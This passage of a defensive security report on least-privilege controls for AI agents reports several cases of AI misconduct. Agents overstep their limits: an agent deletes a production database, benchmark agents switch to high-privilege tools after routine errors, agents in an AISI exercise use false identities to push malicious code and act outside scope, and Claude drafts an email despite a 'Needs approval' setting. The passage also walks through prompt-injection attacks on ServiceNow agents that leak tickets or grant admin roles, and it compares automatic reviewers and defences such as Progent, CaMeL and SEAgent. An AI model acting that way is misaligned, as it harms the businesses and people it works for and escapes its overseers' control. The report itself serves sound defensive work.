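A sandbox can't do this sorting for the payments agent, because every transfer has an effect outside it. The company has to sort payments by its ranking of effects instead, perhaps letting the rent go through under a standing approval and asking a reviewer about any new payee. No one reviews payments below the company's threshold, so a compromised agent can avoid review by splitting one large payment into several small ones. The rule should therefore count the total paid to each account over a period as well as the size of each payment.

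In the invoice example, a rule that checks only the pending action would treat an email to an approved auditor as routine and never send it for review. The rule therefore needs the same history as the reviewer.

### Automatic reviewers

An automatic reviewer is a separate language model that approves or refuses an agent's actions in place of a person. In August 2026, Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. OpenAI's version for Codex is called Auto-review.

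Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains what auto mode's reviewer sees. File reads, searches and edits inside the project go ahead without review, because they change nothing or are easy to undo. For most other actions, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. The agent therefore can't argue for its own actions, but the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

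A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower second check reconsiders what the first flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the second check reduced the share of actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, it increased the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

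The available tests of people and automatic reviewers gave these results:

| Reviewer | Actions in the test | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each, 1,053 in all | 13.6% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 89% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, March version | 52 real actions beyond the user's request | 83% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, March version | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
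| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond the user's request | 90.3% |
| Codex's Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% |

Only the first two rows allow a direct comparison, and all the figures come from companies testing their own products. Auto mode did far better than the testers on obviously dangerous commands. It did worse on the 52 real actions, where the difficulty was usually in judging whether the user had agreed. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history.

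He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that automatic reviewers can also mistake outside text for the user's permission. OpenAI's own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

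An automatic reviewer is probably an improvement for a coding agent whose user would otherwise turn the prompts off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a transfer to a new account is also high-stakes. The company making the payment has an exact record of its approval, so it doesn't need a model to guess from a conversation whether the manager agreed.

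The payments company could still use an automatic reviewer ahead of the manager that can refuse a payment or pass it on to her, but never release one. A mistaken refusal would then delay a payment, and an attack the reviewer missed would still need her approval. She might read less carefully if she assumed the reviewer had caught anything suspicious, so the request should state what the reviewer checked and what it could not confirm.

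## Working out what tools and agents can do in combination

Companies often check an agent's tools one at a time. A payments agent, for example, might be allowed to read the finance mailbox because invoices arrive there, and to send email because suppliers ask when they will be paid. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send one supplier's prices to another or forward payroll emails. No permission check would fail, because the agent is allowed to read the message and to email the recipient.

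*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem that predates agents. On Android phones, an app with access to email credentials could pass them to an app with internet access. That required two apps to cooperate, but a single agent can have both tools and carry text from one to the other in its context.

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 MCP tools on 1,360 servers for three capabilities: taking in outside text, reading private data, and sending data out. They found at least one of these in 1,062 tools, but all three in only two. Checking whether each tool could leak data on its own would therefore have cleared almost all of them. But 487 tools could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out, which gives about 37 million combinations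 that cover all three capabilities. The researchers built ten such combinations from different tools and got private data out with nine of them. The counts are approximate because a language model did the initial sorting, which three people then checked.

### Two meanings of privilege escalation

In ordinary computer security, privilege escalation means exceeding granted authority, for example by gaining access to another user's files or acquiring an administrator's rights. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, extends the term to chains of agents, where authority should narrow as one agent hands work to the next and escalation occurs when it expands instead.

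Ji and colleagues use a stricter definition based on the task. For a user's request q, they define T(q) as the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action τ is an escalation if

τ ∉ T(q)

which means that τ is not in the set. Actions include messages between agents as well as tool calls, and the arguments count too. If the manager asks the agent to pay invoice 882, paying the right supplier is in the set, but paying a different account is outside it, and so is opening the payroll folder.

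They derive five sources of escalation by going through every kind of action in their model of an agent system:

| Source | How it could affect the payments agent |
|---|---|
| A user's request | An employee adds a hostile instruction to a colleague's request |
| The result of a tool call | An invoice contains instructions that the agent follows |
| A database the agent searches for background | Someone has planted a false entry in the supplier notes |
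| A message from another agent | The purchasing agent asks for a change of bank details that the task doesn't need |
| An unverified agent from outside the company | A currency-conversion agent uses its own file tool to read payroll data |

Nobody knows the minimal set in advance. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that their definition assumes someone who already knows the right answer. If the manager writes "pay what we owe this supplier", the necessary payments depend on invoices the agent hasn't read yet. A task may also have two equally good solutions, and a harmless second check of the balance would count as an escalation if the task needed only one check.

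The two definitions can also disagree about the same action:

| What happens | Outside the minimal set? | Beyond the requester's authority? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks for a payment, and the agent also reads payroll emails that she is allowed to read | Yes | No |
| The warehouse employee asks for a payment, and the agent makes it | No | Yes |
| The manager asks for a summary of an invoice, and text in it leads the agent to change a setting that only the finance director may change | Yes | Yes |

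The warehouse employee's case shows a serious gap in the task-based definition. The payment belongs to the minimal set for his request because it is exactly what he asked for, even though he had no right to order it. The usual definition has the opposite gap, because it does not cover unnecessary actions by an agent whose user has broad rights.

It makes sense to use both. A company can enforce granted authority before an action runs because it wrote the grants. The minimal set is easier to judge afterwards, when an auditor can see what the task needed.

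### Drawing the graph

An auditor can find combinations by drawing a graph whose points are people, agents, tools, credentials and data. An arrow means that one point can use or influence another. The agent needs its own arrows, as in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), because its access may differ from that of the person using it. The auditor then starts from a person and follows the arrows forwards to find everything that person can cause, whereas the inventory of routes described earlier works backwards from an effect.

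Suppose the purchasing clerk can use her own login to read supplier invoices and records and to send email. She can also give tasks to the payments agent, which has a bank credential and a token for the whole finance mailbox. The payments agent can pass work to a supplier-records agent, which uses a service account (one that belongs to a program instead of a person) in the finance system.

| Added to the graph | New abilities | Running total |
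|---|---|---|
| The clerk's own login | Read invoices, read supplier records, send email | 3 |
| The payments agent | Pay from the company's account, read the whole finance mailbox | 5 |
| The supplier-records agent | Change suppliers' bank details, change the amount above which payments need approval | 7 |

Her direct permissions cover three abilities and she can reach seven, so the agents add four. The auditor then marks the path to each of the four:

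| Path from the clerk | What she gains | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments agent → bank credential | Payments | Keep, but require the manager's approval |
| Payments agent → mailbox token | Payroll and other private emails | Limit the token to the invoice folder |
| Payments agent → records agent → service account | Changes to suppliers' bank details | Check the clerk's own permission before each change |
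| Payments agent → records agent → service account | Changes to the approval threshold | Remove this permission from the service account |

*CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing privileges between agents, has a simple rule for deciding which growth is wrong. An action should use only the privileges that every participant in the chain holds. For a request that passes through both agents, this means:

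usable authority = clerk ∩ payments agent ∩ records agent

The rule, applied strictly, would stop all four gains, including the payment. But the company wants the clerk to be able to start a payment that the manager then approves. The manager's approval supplies the authority the clerk lacks, and nobody supplies that authority for the other three gains.

The total of seven doesn't measure risk, because changing the approval threshold is much more dangerous than reading invoices. The auditor should therefore address the gains in the order of the effects ranking.

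### Following the text as well as the authority

A graph of logins and credentials leaves out suppliers, because they have no login at the company. But a supplier can send an email that the payments agent will read, and the agent can reach all seven abilities. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who gave it to them, and the provenance graph records where text and data came from and where they can go. The finance mailbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to open it and strangers write the emails in it.

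For the second graph, the auditor starts from every place an outsider can write and follows the arrows to every action the outsider's text could influence. The auditor also follows the arrows from private data to every tool that can send data out. For the payments agent, this second search finds the path from payroll emails through the agent's context to an outgoing message. Checking every sequence of tools would take too long, but labelling each tool with Zhao and colleagues' three capabilities is quick. Any agent or group of agents that has all three should be examined closely.

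The graph overstates what will happen, because an arrow means only that something is possible. It also goes out of date because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent gains abilities without any new code when someone connects another tool or a tool server changes what it offers. The company should redraw the affected part each time this happens. The graph will also miss any agent that nobody registered, so the company still needs the inventory's search for credential holders.

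### Three arrows that hide a lot of authority

A shared service account gives every agent that uses it all the permissions that any of them needs. For example, if the refunds agent shares an account with the supplier-records agent, it can change suppliers' bank details even though it uses the account only to look up addresses. The finance system receives both agents' calls under the same account, so it can't check the requester's permission or record who made the request. Separate accounts solve the problem of excess permissions, but the finance system also needs the person's identity with each call to check the requester's permission.

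When an arrow runs from one agent to a more privileged agent, the weaker agent can use some of the stronger one's authority. The payments agent has no tool for changing bank details, so a review of its tools alone would find nothing wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists a related threat, in which a subagent receives more authority than its subtask needs, so an attacker who compromises it can do damage beyond that subtask. The auditor should check both what the receiving agent will do on request and what authority the sending agent passes along.

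Tools that change permissions or configuration can add arrows to the graph. If the records agent raises the approval threshold from 500 to 1,000 units, a 700-unit payment no longer needs the manager. The payment tool hasn't changed, and its own permission check still passes. When the graph contains a tool like this, the auditor should assume someone has already used it and recount the reachable abilities. These tools don't always have obvious names. In many business systems, permissions are rows in a table, so a general tool for creating records may also be able to create an administrator.

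### Two cases in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software for handling IT tickets and other internal company requests, and Now Assist is its platform for AI agents. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud services, described how one Now Assist agent could get another to do something the user had not asked for.

In AppOmni's test, a user with few privileges could create tickets but could not read other people's. The user put hostile text in a ticket, and an administrator then asked an agent to categorise that ticket. The text led this agent to call a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role.

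Both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, because by default Now Assist agents use the privileges of whoever started the conversation. The access check therefore passed, as it would have for anything the administrator could do. Nothing checked whether the author of the text was allowed to see the confidential ticket, or whether categorising a ticket required an agent that could change records. The default settings also let one agent recruit the other, because they grouped agents on the same channel into one team and made them discoverable to each other.

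ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, agreed in The Hacker News (2025) that it was the expected result of default settings rather than a bug in the AI. Customers therefore have to fix it themselves. AppOmni recommends requiring a person to confirm each use of tools that change records or send email, and putting agents in separate teams according to their tasks. Separate teams remove arrows from the graph, so they help even if the person confirming is careless, but they don't protect against misuse of the tools within a team.

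AppOmni also found a conventional software flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in the channels that let outside agents communicate with ServiceNow. These channels used the same secret for every customer and did not check that callers were who they claimed to be, so anyone who had the secret could act as a user by giving that user's email address.

AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk on its own, because the caller could send messages but not see the replies. It became severe when combined with an example agent that ServiceNow shipped to customers. The agent's tool could create records in any table, including the one that assigns roles, so an outsider could have made a new administrator. Any active agent could run if the impersonated user had permission, even if it wasn't deployed to a chat channel, so a company that listed only its deployed agents would have missed this one.

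ServiceNow fixed the flaw on October 30, 2025, a week after AppOmni reported it, and later removed the example agent. Customers who run the software themselves need at least version 5.1.18 or 5.2.19 of Now Assist AI Agents and 3.15.2 or 4.0.4 of the Virtual Agent API. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents as 5.0.26, while AppOmni gives 5.0.24, so it is safer to treat both as affected. The entry in GCVE, a vulnerability database, classifies the fault as execution with unnecessary privileges, which describes the agent's part well but leaves out the failed identity check. Fixing either part would have prevented this attack, but fixing only the identity check would have left an unnecessarily powerful agent available to the next person who found a way in.

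### Escalation without an attacker

Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate their privileges only when hostile input prompts them to. This assumption keeps their work on defences manageable, and they designed their defence, SEAgent, around it. The Replit agent that deleted a production database is a counterexample, and tests from 2026 add more detail.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks with no attacker. Each task comes with three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones, any of which can do the job. When the agent uses a low-privilege tool, the simulation may return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection. The agent has up to five turns, and the benchmark counts a failure if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

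Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool straight away in only 5 tasks, but it chose one in 13 more after trying a single low-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two.

Those last 35 cases are debatable, because a person whose first two tools had failed might reasonably try a different kind, which the benchmark's rule would count as a failure. The agents also had permission to use all six tools, so none of this is escalation in the usual sense of exceeding granted authority. The tools were simulated and deliberately interchangeable, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a deployed agent would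 do this, but they show that an ordinary timeout can be enough to start it.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of high-privilege tools. After such training, one small model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of unnecessary high-privilege use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at choosing the narrowest tool for a task, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests, worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

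Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 tasks on eight models. Stating each tool's privilege in its description reduced unnecessary high-privilege use by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, however, the agent still escalated, but later, after trying the ordinary tools. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Better descriptions take little effort and are worth having, but even in that best case nearly half the tasks didn't end in a safe completion.

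The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed much more serious behaviour on the live internet. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, both in one run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left accounts and files that later agents found and used, although nobody had designed a way for agents to pass things to each other.

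Nobody had attacked these agents or told them to deceive anyone, but the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Their task was to break into a simulated network. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within the permitted scope, though some agents went outside that scope even with correct instructions. OpenAI explains in its account that the prompt named the systems in scope and several that were out of scope. The prompt did not say how the agents could use the internet.

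AISI warns that most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure whether the agents understood they were dealing with real people. The 10 in 122 figure is therefore not an estimate of how often ordinary office agents would behave this way.

The agents used internet access that AISI had given them for downloading tools, so they didn't break out of the test environment. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. An auditor drawing the graph should therefore keep paths that an agent would try only when stuck. If the payments agent can reach a finance-administration tool that its tasks never need, the company should plan for the agent to try that tool when the bank connection fails.

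## Enforcing least privilege when a tool is called

The surest way to keep the payments agent out of the finance-administration tool is to give it no credential that the tool accepts. The finance system then rejects the call regardless of what the agent has read, even if the harness has a fault. A network limit works similarly. If the agent's machine can connect only to the mail server, the supplier records and the payment service, the agent can't upload an invoice anywhere else.

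Other controls can fail in more ways. A policy that checks each tool call in ordinary code works only if its rules are correct and every call passes through it. Rules about where data came from also need a correct label on every tool and data source. A model that judges each call may itself follow hostile instructions in the text it reads. It therefore makes sense to set up credentials and network limits first, then policies on single calls, then tracking of data between calls, and to use a model's judgement only for cases the other controls can't resolve.

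### Credentials for one person and one task

The warehouse employee could get a payment made because the bank checked only the agent's credential. To prevent this, the harness can send a token with each call that proves who made the request. The company's login system issues the token to the employee, and the agent can't alter it. The payment service then checks his permissions and refuses the call because he may not request payments. The token should also identify the agent, so that the service can check both sets of permissions and the log records who made the request and which agent acted.

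An agent that uses the requester's authority can still have too much access if the requester has broad privileges. The ServiceNow agents acted with an administrator's privileges, so hostile text in a ticket could lead them to use any of those privileges. A task credential grants only the access one task needs. When the manager asks the agent to check invoice 882, for example, the login system could issue a token that lasts 15 minutes and permits reading only that invoice and its supplier's record. The agent couldn't use the token to open the payroll folder, even though the manager has access to it.

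As with an approval, the narrow limits matter more than the short lifetime. Someone also has to decide in advance what each kind of task needs, which is easy for invoices but hard for a request like "sort out this supplier's complaint", where the tools the agent needs depend on what it finds.

### Separating the requester, the approver and the executor

Banks have long divided a payment among several people so that no one can complete it alone. In the payments company, the clerk requests a payment through the agent, the manager approves it, and the payment service executes it. The clerk and the agent can create requests but can't mark them as approved. The manager can approve a request but can't change it or reach the bank. Only the payment service holds the bank credential, and it pays only approved requests. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore create fraudulent requests but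 can't approve or pay them.

Agents can undo this division without anyone noticing. If the manager also uses the payments agent and it has her full authority, it could request a payment and then approve it. A token issued to an agent should never include permission to approve, even if the agent's user has that permission. The manager should approve payments through a separate login that no agent can operate, so she should not do it in a browser where an agent is also working. When she requests a payment herself, the payment service should require a different person's approval.

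### A policy for the payments agent

Even with the right credentials, the agent can request the wrong payment or email the wrong person. A policy can check the details of each call. This one would suit the payments agent, with blocking rules taking priority over the others:

| Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | The message is in the invoice folder | Allow |
| Send email | The recipient is a supplier's contact on file, and the email has no attachment | Allow |
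| Pay | The money would come from any account except the operating account, or the amount is above 5,000 units | Block |
| Pay | The account number belongs to a supplier on file | Ask the manager |
| Anything else | | Block |

Three calls show how it works:

| Proposed call | How the rules apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoice 882 in the invoice folder | The rule for reading email matches | Allowed |
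| Pay 700 units from the operating account to a supplier on file | The blocking rule doesn't match, but the rule for suppliers on file does | Sent to the manager |
| Email the invoice to an address that isn't on file | The rule for sending email doesn't match, so the last row applies | Blocked |

The code compares the call's arguments with company records, so nothing in the invoice can override the check. The last row also blocks any newly connected tool until someone writes a rule for it.

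The policy would still allow an email that gives one supplier's prices to another. The recipient is on file and there is no attachment, so the email meets every condition. To stop that email, the harness would need to track where the text came from.

### Progent and policies that change during a task

A fixed policy is practical for the payments agent because most of its tasks are alike. A general assistant's tasks vary more, from summarising email to booking a flight. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a new policy for each task, which ordinary code then enforces. The rules resemble those in the table, in that each names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Forbidding rules come first, and the code blocks any call that matches no rule.

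Sometimes the policy has to change partway through. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, nobody knows which tools it needs until it has read the email. A hostile email could exploit the same moment to ask for extra permissions. Progent lets the model propose a change, then uses a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

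A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. After the agent reads invoice 882, its policy could narrow from "request payments to any supplier on file" to "request 700 units for this supplier" without approval. Adding a new payee would require approval. A hostile invoice may lead the model to propose that payee, but the change can't take effect without approval. The solver doesn't check whether the payee is legitimate, so the approver has to.

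In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers automatically accepted every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few requests to answer.

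Progent assumes that the user's request is honest. If the warehouse employee asks for a payment, the model will write a policy that permits it, so the company still needs to check his authority. One version of Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools, but it can't check calls to the agent's built-in tools that don't pass through it. A network limit would still apply to those tools.

### CaMeL and the separation of plans from data

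CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides which tools to call. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that sets out which calls to make and when.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it.
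3. An interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks any data policies before each tool call.

To pay invoice 882, the program might read it, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account number and request the payment. The planning model never reads the invoice, so hostile text in it can't add a step that emails the payroll file to a stranger.

The invoice can still supply a false amount. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. Hostile text in the message supplied the attacker's ID, and the agent followed its plan and gave the attacker access. A data policy could have blocked an ID taken from a message, but the owner had told the agent to get it there. The payments agent likewise has to take the amount from the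 invoice, but it can and should use the account number in the company's records.

The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three agents summarise job applications from a database and send the summary to a colleague. All three agents used CaMeL, but without data policies. Hostile text in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its instructions to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated those instructions as trusted and also sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

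The researchers fixed this by sending untrusted text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. On their multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channel. The 0.2% rate suggests that CaMeL on each agent protects well against ordinary attacks, but it is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows how the agents are connected.

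### SEAgent and rules about paths

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues designed, tracks data without requiring a complete plan in advance. The operator first labels the parts of the system:

| Part | Labels |
|---|---|
| Tool | What it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are trusted and personal |
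| Agent | Trusted or unverified |
| Database | Whether its contents are trusted and personal |

SEAgent then builds a graph as the agents work. It starts with an arrow from the user to the first agent. Each tool call adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and the result adds one back. Messages between agents and text from databases add arrows too. This graph records what has happened in the current round of work, while the graph of combined permissions shows everything that could happen.

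Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against rules about paths. One rule denies any path from a tool that returns untrusted outside data to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another denies sending an email if the agent has read highly sensitive personal data. The remaining two block calls that follow from an untrusted database or an unverified agent, unless the tool has low sensitivity. SEAgent applies the most specific rule that matches, and depending on the rule, it denies the call, allows it or prompts the user.

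When a round ends, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' context. Otherwise, a web search in the morning could block an unrelated action in the afternoon. If a later task needs earlier information, a memory component restores the relevant entries and their arrows, so the graph still shows where untrusted text came from.

For the payments agent, the rule on outside data would block every invoice payment, because the agent reads a stranger's email and then requests a transfer. The company would have to change "deny" to "ask" for payments. The email rule would stop the agent from sending an email after reading payroll messages. The earlier table prevents the same leak by keeping the agent out of the payroll folder, so SEAgent's rule would matter mainly if the agent needed those messages for another task. The rule also covers only the email tool, and SEAgent allows actions by default. If the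 agent could also upload files, SEAgent would allow an upload unless another rule covered it. Blocking by default would be safer for payments.

### SEAgent's results and assumptions

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier system that gives each tool its own isolated model and has a central model plan the work.

| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
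|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through a poisoned database, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 43–55% through the central model, 3–6% through a tool's model | 0% |
| Correct calls, tasks with one tool | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| Correct calls, tasks with two tools | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
| Correct calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |
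| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks | Not applicable | 5–18% | 0–5% |

SEAgent's 0% result is believable because, if the labels are right, its rules apply regardless of how hostile text is worded. But the researchers wrote the rules for the kinds of attack they tested, and they measured protection and usefulness on different benchmarks. The usefulness figures come from API-Bank, where few tasks triggered a rule, so they don't show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks, some of which involve payments, SEAgent would have blocked.

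SEAgent's memory component was off in those API-Bank tests. When the researchers turned it on and used the original conversations, 50.0% of calls in two-tool tasks were correct, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent. The average over all tasks fell less, from 73.0% to 68.3%. In another test with several agents, SEAgent met more of the users' goals than an unprotected system, but its policies were off, so the result doesn't show how much useful work they block. The evidence on attacks by unverified agents is a case study.

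The design also assumes that all tools come from a trusted supplier and have correct labels. If a tool labelled as read-only also changes records, the rule on sensitive writes won't apply to it. In the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them. The labels don't change while the system runs.

Choosing labels can also require judgement. SEAgent's only two false alarms occurred when an agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so the label would also let a hostile edit influence those actions.

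### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed sets of attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that results from fixed attacks have been misleading before. Twelve earlier defences relied on the model or on detecting hostile text, and most had a reported attack success rate near zero. Other researchers then designed attacks for each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

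Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack that disguised the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, so that the model writing the policy would permit it. On a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. The disguised attack succeeded less often, in 2.6% of cases, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks of their own, one of them automated, and found that they raised the success rate only slightly.

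This evidence is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds agent security tools, their study hasn't been peer-reviewed, and they used one hand-written attack. They didn't try to reach a harmful goal using only calls the policy already allowed, which is probably the better strategy against a fixed rule.

The evidence against relying on a model's judgement is stronger. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in application code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The tests covered secrets in a model's replies rather than tool calls, where the right decision is often less clear.

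Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. According to Anthropic figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with 100. Newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but anyone who can send the company one invoice can still send 100. A model can usefully check things that rules can't, such as whether an email's tone or content suits its recipient, as long as the model can only stop a call or refer it to a person.

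### How much useful work policies block

People often object that strict policies stop agents from doing their jobs. Tests in 2026 support this objection, though the effect varies widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares Progent and CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks, and *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares CaMeL with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to filter hostile text.

| Study | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
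|---|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues | None | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Progent | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| *The Devil is in the Context* | PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |

The studies used different set-ups, so only figures within a study are comparable. Narisetty and colleagues measured task completion during attacks, while the *SecureClaw* figures come from runs without attacks. The SecureClaw team was also testing a rival system and had to adapt the other two to its set-up. Narisetty and colleagues report that in CaMeL's own evaluation, it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Part of the gap between 77% and the later figures may come from the choice of model, since Peters-Gill and colleagues found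 that their multi-agent version of CaMeL lowered task completion less for stronger models.

PromptArmor completed far more tasks than CaMeL and let through only slightly more attacks, so it may be the better choice for an assistant that can do little damage. But a filter that depends on a model is a weak last defence for payments, because an attacker who adapts to it could succeed more often than the measured 7.5%.

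How much enforcement reduces task completion depends heavily on the task. In Narisetty and colleagues' banking tests, Progent cut the attack success rate from 19.0% to 1.9%, and the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with or without it. In tests with Slack messages, task completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The samples were small, with eight user tasks in each group, but the difference is plausible. A rule can check a payment's payee, amount and account, whereas what an agent should do with a chat message often depends on its content.

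Rules about tools are harder to apply to agents that mainly run shell commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose only tool ran any command, so a rule about which tool to use would have had almost nothing to restrict. Classifiers meant to detect unsafe chat gave limited protection, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded on a set of especially vulnerable cases. Stricter instructions in the prompt cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but their effect on useful work varied by model. For these agents, limits on access to files, credentials and the network are a better starting point.

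The payments company can limit the drawbacks by writing its own short policy for a few known tasks and sending uncertain payments to the manager instead of blocking them. That also avoids the extra model calls for writing policies, which Narisetty and colleagues put at about 15 times the usual number per task. The manager will still have to answer some unnecessary requests, especially when a supplier is new.

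### What a review of 21 permission systems found

A good policy can fail if the code that enforces it has a mistake. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems, including Progent, that let users influence what an agent may do. Eleven use formal methods to define their policies, and 12 enforce policies without relying on a model's judgement. None has formally verified enforcement code, meaning code mathematically proven to always apply the policy as written. Two have formal analyses of their designs, but not of their code.

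The systems can still work without a proof, and most ordinary business software has none either. But Progent's guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval applies to its design, and a programming mistake could still break it. Michael and Roesner argue that verification is realistic here because the enforcement code is a small part of an agent. This is another reason to keep the payment service small and its rules few.

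They also found that only one of the 21 systems included malicious users in its threat model. Most guarded against agents that were misled by outside text or made their own mistakes, so a company that adopted one of these would still have to use credentials to limit what the warehouse employee could do.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though its email permission was set to "Needs approval". Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it. A draft does little harm, but if a company relied on that setting for payments, the model would decide when to ask a manager for approval.

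## Re-checking facts that can change before the action

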